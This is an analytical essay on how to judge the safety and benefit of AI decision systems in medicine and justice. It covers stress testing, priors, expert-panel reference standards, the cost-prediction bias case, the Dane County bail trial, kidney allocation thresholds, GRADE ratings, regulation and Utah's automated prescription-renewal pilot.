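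Stress tests create the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose one prescription renewal request in 1,000 involves a deadly combination of drugs. If a developer gives the system 3,000 realistic test requests with such combinations and it refuses every one, its failure rate on them is probably below 1 in 1,000. Its rate of this error across all requests is then probably below one in a million. Establishing that from ordinary requests would take three million of them without such an error. In one such stress test, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused all of these crashes. An AI system may fail in ways that no person would, and testers can include only the dangers they know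 or can imagine.

Developers also have evidence about a system before anyone uses it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a self-driving car except its mileage. The post argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, and asks how much safe driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

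Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a design is sound, with a failure rate of one in a million, and think there is a 10% chance of a flaw that raises the rate to 1 in 10,000. After 30,000 cases without a failure, the probability of the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If they had initially put the probability of a flaw at 50%, it would fall only to about 5%. The record is the same in both cases, so the difference in final confidence reflects the engineers' initial estimate, and a company selling the product has an incentive to start at 90%. The post acknowledges that the result depends on the initial estimate and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

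Leaving out prior knowledge can also lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that treating an upper bound as a cautious estimate may backfire. For example, a new system with no deaths in 1,000 cases has an upper bound of 3 deaths in 1,000. If ordinary care is known to kill 1 patient in 1,000, a hospital that compared the two numbers would reject the new system, even if everything known about its design suggested that it was safer. Winkler and colleagues prefer to state the prior openly so that others can challenge it.

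A safety case is a structured argument, based on these kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo starts with the aim that its cars should pose no unreasonable risk. It breaks this down into possible hazards, sets a standard that each new version must meet, and records the test results. Independent reviewers examine whether the process is sound, and the crash record later serves as a check on whether the argument was right. For a prescription system, the claims might be that the system detects every listed drug combination, that it refuses requests when the record is incomplete, and that a pharmacist sees every refusal.

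The people who write a safety case usually want to reach its conclusion, and a hazard that nobody thought of leaves no visible gap in the argument. A long argument can also seem more certain than it is. If it depends on five independent claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. A hospital should therefore give the safety case to a reviewer whose job is to find missing hazards. It should also ask what observation after launch would show that a claim was false.

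### What a single case can reveal

A report of one patient ranks near the bottom of the evidence hierarchy. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says that without the prompt she would have sent him home.

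This is fairly good evidence that the tool helped one child, but weak evidence that it benefits patients on average, because it doesn't show how many others received useless tests or the wrong drug after an alert. A patient who gets better after an AI recommendation might also have recovered without it.

Even a few cases of severe harm can be informative, because some events almost never happen without a special cause. In 1961 doctors in Australia and Germany linked thalidomide, which many women had taken for morning sickness, to severe limb malformations after seeing fairly small numbers of affected babies. Suppose a complication normally affects one person in a million, and a clinic sees it twice among 1,000 patients who followed an AI system's advice. The chance of two or more such cases by coincidence is about one in two million. Some coincidences will occur because many clinics are watching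 for many complications, but two cases would justify an urgent investigation, even though a trial of 10,000 patients might have contained none.

A case is most convincing when the harm followed the advice quickly, a known mechanism connects the two, and other causes are unlikely. AI advice is easier to retest than a suspect drug, which doctors could not ethically give to another pregnant woman. A hospital that has kept the patient's record and the software version can run the same case again, then change one detail, such as whether the patient has a dialysis catheter, to see whether the advice changes. These tests may prove that the system gives dangerous advice, but whether the advice caused the harm also depends on what the clinician did with it and how the patient would have fared without it.

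Reports of harm are a poor basis for estimating its frequency, because many cases go unreported and the number of people who used the product may be unknown. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance on drugs advises against calculating frequencies from voluntary reports and recommends applying the rule of three to the original trials instead. This approach can make a reaction that never appeared in the trials look more common than it is.

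### Who has to report an AI failure

Self-driving cars have one of the strictest reporting systems for AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, requires operators to report crashes, including many with only minor damage, and it can investigate if it suspects reports are inconsistent. The agency publishes the reports, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which outside researchers also need to calculate its crash rates.

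Makers of regulated medical devices in the United States must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and doctors and patients can also report problems. But the FDA's public database does not show how often people used each device, and many AI tools that clinicians consult are not regulated as devices. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. During the AI Consult trial, Agweyu and colleagues had to report every serious adverse event to ethics committees and an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning about it. Those trial requirements do not automatically continue in routine use.

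Other schemes cover AI more broadly. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, relies largely on news stories. It can alert people to a new kind of failure, but a wrong dose that no journalist hears about is unlikely to appear in it.

A hospital can improve its own records by saving the software version, the information the system received, the system's advice, the clinician's action, the patient's outcome and the total number of recommendations. If the hospital shares a serious case, others using the same version can test their copies the same day, before another patient is harmed.

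## Decisions where the right answer is disputed

Hospitals can count an AI system's failures only if people agree on what a failure is. They often don't, and whether more data would help depends on what they disagree about.

| What people dispute | Example | What more data can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The facts of a case | Does this X-ray show pneumonia? | Sometimes the whole dispute, if a later test or the course of the illness reveals the answer |
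| Which outcome to measure | Should extra care go to the patients who will cost most or to the sickest? | How far the choice changes who gets help, but not what the care is for |
| How to trade outcomes against each other | How many people should pay bail needlessly to prevent one crime? | How many of each a policy causes, but not the acceptable ratio |

### Experts who disagree about a case

When no test can establish the truth, researchers often use an expert panel's verdict as the reference standard. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 such studies in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025). Almost a third of the studies tested AI or other software. In 33% of the studies, the experts judged each case independently and the researchers combined their answers by a rule such as majority vote. In 27%, the experts discussed every case.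 In 11%, they discussed only the cases they had disagreed on, and in 8%, another expert broke the tie. The remaining studies did not make clear how the panel decided. The typical panel had three members, and researchers asked the experts how sure they were in only 5% of studies. In 18%, the panel saw the result of the test being evaluated, which could sway its verdict.

Combining opinions makes the verdict easier to reproduce. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to judge 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in two panels of three. The panels' majority votes agreed with each other more than individual readers did on all six findings, and online discussion improved agreement further on some. Two panels can still agree and both be wrong, as the doctors in Kano were when they left out the same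 anaemia tests.

Small panels are also unreliable when the profession is divided. Suppose 60% of radiologists would say that an X-ray shows pneumonia and 40% would say it doesn't. A random panel of three will vote for pneumonia 65% of the time, so the same AI answer could be marked right or wrong depending on who was on the panel. In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues studied an AI system that scores breast cancer samples for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drugs. They found that its measured accuracy depended heavily on which experts were on the reference panel.

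Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, worked out what disagreement does to a score. If a share p of experts would give the majority answer, another expert with similar training will give it with probability p, so

expected accuracy = p.

When experts are scored against the majority answer, a typical expert scores 90% if nine in ten agree but 60% if six in ten agree, which is not much better than tossing a coin. A test on 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists showed a similar pattern. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when the five were close to unanimous, and 63% of the time when they had split three to two.

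Counting the majority expert answer as correct can make a weak AI system look as good as an expert. Suppose a benchmark has 500 clear cases, in which 95% of experts would give the same answer, and 500 divided cases, in which 60% would. A typical expert will match the majority in 475 of the clear cases and 300 of the divided ones, for a score of 775. An AI system that matches the majority in 425 clear cases and 350 divided ones will also score 775. But it makes 75 mistakes on cases that almost any expert would get right, compared with the expert's 25.

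The same thing happens with real data. When the panel agreed about whether an X-ray showed a tube, wire or other support device, radiologists beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 22 points out of 100. When the panel split three to two, the AI models did slightly better than the radiologists. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern for skin conditions. In one dataset, dermatologists beat the AI by 92% to 82% when the panel was unanimous, but when its members all disagreed, dermatologists scored 62% and the AI 63%. In a second dataset, the gap shrank from 23 points to 11.

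Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out disputed cases. *Ran Score* (2026) describes a panel of six radiologists that required four votes for a label and excluded uncertain findings. This produces a cleaner reference standard, but doctors most want help with the uncertain findings. Elangovan and colleagues would keep such cases and report accuracy separately for each level of agreement, which would reveal the 75 mistakes in the example.

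*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends another option, scoring a system against the full range of expert opinion. Suppose three of five experts see pneumonia, one AI system puts the chance at 60%, and another puts it at 100%. Against the majority label, the first system gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the second gets a perfect 0. Against all five votes, the first gets 0.24 and the second gets 0.40, so the first now does better because its estimate matches the split among the experts. The votes are still only opinions, so the patient's chance of having pneumonia may be quite different from 60%.

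Disagreement among experts also makes any single figure for their agreement with an AI less certain. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) compared an AI system with five pathologists on 1,144 cell nuclei from five patients. They agreed about 55% of the time, but the estimate ranged from 41% to 65% depending on assumptions about how pathologists vary and whether their errors coincide with the AI's. Olayinka argues that studies should publish this kind of range.

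### When more information settles the facts

A biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, but other disagreements are harder to resolve. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases where they judged whether an AI system's answer to a health question met a given criterion. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Fuller descriptions should help, but probably not much, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The researchers could not identify a cause for most of the variation.

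Some disputes that look factual are partly about definitions. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of specialists who identify plasma cells in bone marrow, each applying a slightly different version of a standard that nobody has fully written down. An AI system that matches one specialist's labels 94% of the time is not necessarily right about 94% of the cells. Examining a borderline cell more closely won't show where the category ends. Following patients might show which boundary best predicts who needs treatment, which would be a good reason to adopt that boundary.

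When the right answer is disputed, researchers can at least say so openly. In a study described in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), researchers found systematic disagreement with the original labels on some X-rays and set up a new panel. They treated one borderline grade as uncertain instead of counting it as "yes" or "no", and called the new labels a competing reference, not a proven improvement.

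### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

An algorithm can predict accurately and still do harm if it predicts the wrong thing. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help was meant for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Insurance claims recorded cost precisely, and care for sicker people generally cost more.

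*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced more barriers to care and had less reason to trust the health system. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score, but Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that they would have made up 46.5% if the algorithm had ranked equally sick patients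 equally.

They then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
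| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost algorithm was best at finding costly patients and the illness algorithm was best at finding sick ones, so comparing their accuracy can't show which one to use. A trial could show which patients benefit most from the extra help, and they may not be the sickest. A health system would still have to decide how to weigh better health against lower bills.

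Doctors had the final say over many enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic illnesses would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on an algorithm that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same scores shrank by 84%. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule requiring hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. A hospital would have had to examine the cost algorithm because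 it used age and sex, but the rule does not specify which outcome a tool should predict.

### A risk score for bail in Dane County

People who agree on the facts and on which outcomes matter can still disagree about how to trade those outcomes off against each other. American judges face this problem after an arrest. They can release someone on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail, which may keep a person who cannot pay in jail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

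In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they describe as the first randomised trial of such a score in real courts. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and judges saw the score and recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not influence the number.

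The early results cover 1,891 people. Judges granted signature bonds to 74.4% of those whose scores they saw and 74.8% of the others. New crimes were about equally common in the two groups (27.3% and 28.0%), as were missed court dates (29.7% and 29.3%). Weak evidence suggested that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the judges gave the score some weight. Their decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they did not. The share of people given cash bail barely changed, so the score seems to have affected which people were given cash bail more than how many.

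Showing judges the score did not make their decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and granting a signature bond to someone who went on to offend or miss court. Cases were randomly assigned to be decided with or without the score, so the unknown behaviour of people given cash bail cancelled out in the comparison. The rate of mistakes was about the same in both groups. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more mistakes, especially needless cash bail. In the cases judges decided without seeing the score, the recommendation was cash bail for 36% of people, while the judges required it from 25%.

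Counting mistakes this way treats needless bail as being as bad as a new crime. Suppose following the recommendation instead of the judge would mean 80 more needless bail orders and 20 fewer crimes for every 1,000 people. The judge does better if both mistakes count equally, but the recommendation does better if one crime is more than four times as bad as one needless bail order. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers new crimes much worse than needless bail. Data from more cases would make the estimates of 80 and 20 more precise but would not show how much worse a crime is than a needless bail order.

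*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial's data to search for better scoring rules, but someone must first say how good or bad each result is. State laws differ even on which results count. When Imai and colleagues wrote, Arizona and Iowa told judges to weigh both new crimes and missed court dates, while New York's law focused on missed court dates.

### Which kidneys should leave the queue

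A transplant service faces a similar choice when a donated kidney is hard to place. American hospitals receive offers in the order of a national waiting list, and kidneys deteriorate while the offers go out. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Sending a kidney out of sequence may save it but passes over people who were next in line.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (October 2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built an AI system that estimates the probability, p, that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the cost of leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue at 1 and the cost of needlessly bypassing the queue at β. The expected cost is then 1 − p if the kidney stays in sequence and βp if it leaves, so it should stay when

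p ≥ 1/(1 + β).

Pollack and colleagues chose β = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 67%. One group of middling kidneys in their data had a 99% confidence interval for p of 50% to 66%, so the system would send them out of sequence. Someone who thought a needless bypass was twice as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue would set β at 2. The threshold would then fall to 33%, and the same kidneys would stay in sequence.

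The system acts only when the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold and its two models do not conflict. It decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys and left the rest for review, which the test simulated with a more complex model. Of the reasonable-quality kidneys that hospitals had discarded, the system flagged 70% for faster placement, but it would also have sent 17% of the easily placed kidneys out of sequence. Nobody has used it to allocate real kidneys, so how many it would save is unknown.

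Pollack and colleagues cite Obermeyer's study as a warning against copying past decisions. They therefore asked an AI agent to compare the system's 113 rules with the medical literature. It recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and reconsidering eight. Six of the eight concerned acute kidney injury in the donor. Transplant teams had often turned down kidneys from these donors, but recent studies suggest that many work well.

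The audit was exploratory. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize rules of this kind, and physicians have not yet checked its verdicts. Still, an audit like this is a sensible way to find rules that rest on outdated medicine, since a physician can review 113 rules far more easily than 21,574 kidneys. It cannot be used to check β, because no medical study can establish how unfair it is to pass over a patient.

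### Grounds for deferring without an agreed answer

If evidence cannot settle such a dispute, the case for deferring has to rest partly on something else, possibly agreement among the people affected. A transplant service could ask patients how bad it is to pass over a patient needlessly and set β accordingly. Patients the system later passed over would then have had a say in the rule. However, those near the top of the list lose from a low β and those further down may gain, so the service would do better to ask people who don't yet know their place. They may still disagree. If 60% want β to be 0.5 and 40% want it to be 2, a majority vote would set it at 0.5 without producing agreement.

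Others accept that people will go on disagreeing and look for a fair procedure instead. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed an influential one in the 1990s for health insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments. They proposed that insurers publish their reasons, rely on considerations that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, hear appeals and revise decisions in response, and have someone enforce these requirements. Under a similar procedure, an arrestee could challenge both the facts behind a risk score and the formula that turned the score into a recommendation.

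Appeals work only if they come in time. A patient cannot halt the allocation of a deteriorating kidney, so she could only contest the rule afterwards, if she ever learned that it had passed her over. In Dane County, defence lawyers could tell the judge about an arrestee's job or family at the hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a related trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from files alone, so the arrestee could not point out what the score had missed. A fair procedure also cannot make up for poor predictions, and it is better to have no score than a useless one that people can appeal.

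A third position restricts the AI to factual predictions and leaves the trade-offs to people. This is attractive because ordinary evidence of accuracy can then justify deferring to those predictions. Dane County's system already separates risk scores from a formula that takes account of local tolerance for misbehaviour, so a county could replace the formula and keep the scores. Pollack's system separates p from β in the same way. In a study that Pollack and colleagues cite, healthcare professionals also wanted AI to support decisions about scarce resources without replacing clinical expertise.

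But the cost algorithm met this restriction and still did harm. It made factual predictions that were accurate for both races, and people decided what to do with them. The value judgment was in choosing to predict cost. The other two systems have the same weakness. A score that predicts new crimes depends on which crimes count and, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, on which groups the police watch most closely. The kidney system predicts whether transplant teams will accept a kidney, so it can repeat their habit of refusing good ones.

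Restricting the AI to predictions is therefore a good rule only if people also choose openly what it predicts. A hospital can find out how much that choice matters by training versions of the system to predict different reasonable targets, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and comparing which patients each version selects. If the versions select nearly the same patients, the hospital can proceed without settling the dispute. If the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one version to another, the hospital needs a fair way to choose the target before it relies on either version's accuracy.

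The same check works for trade-offs. In Pollack's data, the estimated chance of early acceptance was below 7% for one group of badly scarred kidneys and above 88% for one group of healthy ones. People who think a needless bypass is anywhere from one-seventh to 13 times as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue would agree on what to do with both groups. A published rule and a right of appeal matter most for the kidneys in between, where the choice of β determines who gets the transplant.

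## Combining the evidence into a standard

A hospital choosing an AI system usually has several kinds of evidence. For a deterioration alert, it might have the vendor's accuracy figures, a trial from another country and a before-and-after study from a neighbouring hospital. The most widely used method in medicine for rating such a mixture is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which Gordon Guyatt and an international group began developing in 2000.

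### How GRADE rates evidence

GRADE raters take one outcome at a time and rate their certainty about the effect on it as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Raters then lower the rating, by one level or two, for any of five problems:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as losing track of many patients
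- inconsistency, where results differ between studies and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes are unlike those in the decision at hand
- imprecision, where the confidence interval includes effects that would lead to different decisions
- publication bias, where researchers or companies have probably held back disappointing results

Three features can raise the rating, mostly for observational studies. The first is a large effect, which raises it by one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two if the change is at least fivefold. The second is a dose-response pattern, in which more treatment goes with more effect. The third is confounding that should have hidden the effect, as when sicker patients received the treatment and still did better.

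Waymo's crash record is observational, so its rating would start at low. But its cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, which is enough to raise the rating by two levels if raters accept the figures for human drivers. The German mammography study found 18% more cancers with AI, an effect too small to raise its rating.

### Rating the Taiwanese alert

Suppose an English hospital wants to know whether ECG-based warnings would reduce deaths within 90 days. The best evidence is the Taiwanese trial, where the hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

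The evidence starts at high because the trial was randomised. Physicians knew when they had received a warning, but that could hardly affect the count of deaths, so risk of bias does not lower the rating. With a single trial, raters cannot check for inconsistency. The interval runs from a reduction of about 13 deaths per 1,000 patients to a reduction of less than one, and a hospital might not pay for the smaller benefit, so imprecision lowers the rating to moderate. The English hospital has different patients and fewer intensive care beds, and it would probably get a newer version of the software. These differences make the evidence indirect, which lowers the rating to low. Many of the investigators may profit from sales, but that alone does not show that anyone has hidden a trial. The effect is not large enough to raise the rating.

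Another rater might reasonably stop at moderate. GRADE still requires judgment, but it makes each judgment visible, so the hospital can see that a second trial in England would help more than another accuracy study.

The New Jersey study of rapid response alerts also found fewer deaths. Its certainty rating starts at low and drops to very low because the hospitals trained staff and replaced their record system at about the same time. The study makes a benefit from such warnings a little more plausible but does not remove the doubts about the Taiwanese trial.

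GRADE treats the recommendation as a separate step. A panel weighs the benefits against the harms, how patients value them, the cost, the alternatives, and whether staff can and will carry out the plan. It then makes a strong recommendation, which nearly all patients should follow, or a conditional one, which depends on circumstances. The English hospital might benefit more from spending the money on another night nurse, so a conditional recommendation to try the alerts and count deaths would be sensible.

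A recommendation can be conditional even when the evidence is strong, as with anticoagulants for patients at low risk of stroke, who may reasonably make different choices from one another. Weak evidence can occasionally support a strong recommendation, for example when a patient will probably die and the only treatment might save her.

### How the cost of error moves the bar

A hospital can make two mistakes about an AI system. It can adopt one that does harm, or reject one that would have helped. If G is the gain from adopting a system that turns out to be better than current care, and H is the harm from adopting one that turns out to be worse, adopting it is the better bet when

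probability that the system is better > H ÷ (G + H).

If a good system would save four lives a year and a bad one would cause 12 extra deaths a year, the hospital should be more than 75% sure the system is good before adopting it. If the hospital could detect a bad system and switch it off within a month, the harm would fall to about one death and the threshold to 20%. The lower threshold is justified only if someone is counting deaths and has the authority to switch the system off. This calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, which is often better when trial results are due soon.

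### Comparing the AI with the person available

A similar calculation can determine who should make a particular decision. For each candidate,

expected loss = (wrongful actions × cost of each) + (wrongful refusals × cost of each).

The decision should go to either the AI or the person who would otherwise make it, whichever has the lower expected loss. The AI should be compared with that person, not with an ideal doctor.

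Suppose a doctor and an AI system review the same 1,000 requests to renew a prescription. The doctor renews 4 that she should have stopped and needlessly delays 30. The AI system renews 6 that it should have stopped and needlessly delays 20. Which of them does better depends on how much worse an unsuitable renewal is than a needless delay.

| Cost of an unsuitable renewal | Doctor's loss | AI's loss | Loss if nobody decides |
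|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a pharmacist can usually put it right) | 46 | 44 | 950 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 950 |
| 100 (often permanent harm) | 430 | 620 | 950 |

The AI is slightly better than the doctor when mistakes are easy to reverse and clearly worse when they are not. The last column assumes that 950 of the 1,000 patients need the drug, and that going without it does no more harm than a delay. This assumption favors having nobody decide, but the AI still does better in every row. Having nobody decide would be better only if an unsuitable renewal did more than 155 units of harm.

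These figures assume that the error rates are known. Suppose the AI has handled only 60 test requests, with no unsuitable renewals. By the rule of three, its true rate of unsuitable renewals could be as high as 50 per 1,000. At that rate, if each unsuitable renewal counts as a loss of 10, the AI's total loss would be about 520, still less than 950. If each counts as a loss of 100, the total would be about 5,020. So when there is no doctor, weak evidence can be enough if an error would have mild consequences, but not if it could do permanent harm.

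### The objection from scarcity

On this reasoning, the patients with the fewest doctors get the least tested AI. A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when researchers in poor countries compared a short course of the drug zidovudine with a placebo for preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies, although a longer course already worked in rich countries. Defenders argued that most of the women would otherwise have received nothing. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe objected in 1997 that researchers should not use a lack of care caused by poverty to justify withholding a treatment that worked.

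The objection has force against governments and companies. A sick person in a village without a clinic must choose between the AI and nobody tonight, but the health ministry may be able to hire a nurse or pay for a telephone line to a doctor, and it should compare the AI with those options. If it compares the AI only with nobody, its own failure to provide staff becomes a reason never to provide them. An AI system may also make more errors among poor patients if its developers tested it on records from richer places.

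Refusing to use the AI until the evidence would satisfy a rich hospital could still lead to deaths. A fairer rule would let scarcity justify using a system earlier, but only for a fixed period in which the developer or the ministry pays to follow patients. This is feasible, since the low-cost clinics in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult now have better evidence about their AI system than many American hospitals have about theirs.

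### What regulators accept now

In the United States, the evidence a developer needs depends first on whether its software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from that category if it supports a health professional's decision, does not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs, and lets the professional review the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

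The exemption allows an explanation to replace evidence. That would be reasonable if clinicians who saw the reasons reliably caught the errors, but the health workers in Kano did not.

Most AI systems that count as devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For software that reads scans, this usually means an accuracy study on stored images. Developers can also submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates, how the company will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. This makes sense for software that changes faster than trials can run, but testing only the accuracy of a new version cannot establish that it still helps patients.

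*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Six reported a randomised trial, which is 0.9% of all the devices and 1.6% of the 368 whose summaries gave a study design. Three reported patient outcomes. The summaries may omit some evidence, and researchers have run trials of some devices after clearance. Still, clearance alone gives a hospital little reason to think that a device improves patients' health.

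Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to buy, asks for more evidence as the stakes rise. Its evidence standards framework, revised in 2022 to cover AI, has three tiers. Tier A is for technologies that help services run, such as scheduling software. Tier B is for those that inform people or help them communicate. Tier C is for those that diagnose, treat or guide care. For Tier C, NICE expects studies showing the claimed benefits, though it does not always require a randomised trial.

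NICE can also allow early use while hospitals collect evidence, as it did in January 2025 for four AI tools that help staff find broken bones on X-rays. In 2023 it had advised limiting the use of AI on chest X-rays requested by family doctors to research. A clinician still reads every X-ray for fractures, and patients with a missed fracture often return because it still hurts, so these errors are easier to put right than a missed lung cancer.

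The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, or if it sorts emergency patients by urgency. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, achieve suitable accuracy and monitor the system after launch. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and must know about automation bias. The act does not require a trial or proof of better patient outcomes, although EU medical device law requires a clinical evaluation.

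The act applies in stages. Bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The original dates for high-risk systems were August 2026 for listed uses such as emergency triage and August 2027 for medical devices. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" package, proposed in November 2025, delays these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

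### Utah's staged pilot

Utah's prescription pilot is the clearest attempt so far to withdraw human review in steps. The contract appears in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Officials and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The service covers 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of dose.

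Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 online urgent-care visits. The company's two founders were among its authors. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study did not test prescription renewals or follow patients, so under GRADE it would be very low-certainty evidence that automated renewal is safe.

The difference matters for some drugs on the list, such as flecainide, which the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found increased deaths among patients who had had a heart attack. The decision to renew it depends on whether the patient has developed heart disease since the last prescription. The AI asks about new medical events, but some patients will forget or misunderstand a diagnosis.

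Under the contract, physician review is reduced in three phases. Once physicians have checked 250 patients' renewals in advance and another 1,000 afterwards, they review only 5–10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the 250 and 1,000 limits as applying to each group of medicines, which would mean far more review. In every phase, the AI must refer complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

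In April 2026 the state told the medical licensing board that the AI must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. The contract lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but does not set a pass mark. Without one, officials and the company could decide what counts as safe after seeing the results.

The last phase also protects poorly against rare errors. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and one is dangerous, a review of a random 10% has only a 10% chance of including it. The company must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient whose kidneys slowly fail may never connect the damage to a renewal.

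Eleven of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot in a letter dated 20 April 2026, although press reports dated the letter to March. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason to continue the first phase, but it does not justify starting the second.

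By the end of September, Doctronic had received 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600, according to figures Nonalgorithmic took from a report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and radio station KUER. The company says the results show 97% agreement with doctors and no harm to patients. According to an earlier Fierce Healthcare summary of the pilot's first five months, a 97% figure came from adding the renewals that a second physician accepted to the 91% that the first had accepted. This measure is lenient, because if two physicians each approved 91% of renewals at random, at least one of them would approve 99%.

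In 13 cases, or roughly 2% if they reviewed about 600 renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, but ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the data for the state. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but the clinicians judged the AI on information it had gathered itself. Researchers whom Nonalgorithmic quotes from JAMA Internal Medicine point out that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and that public documents do not show whether the AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

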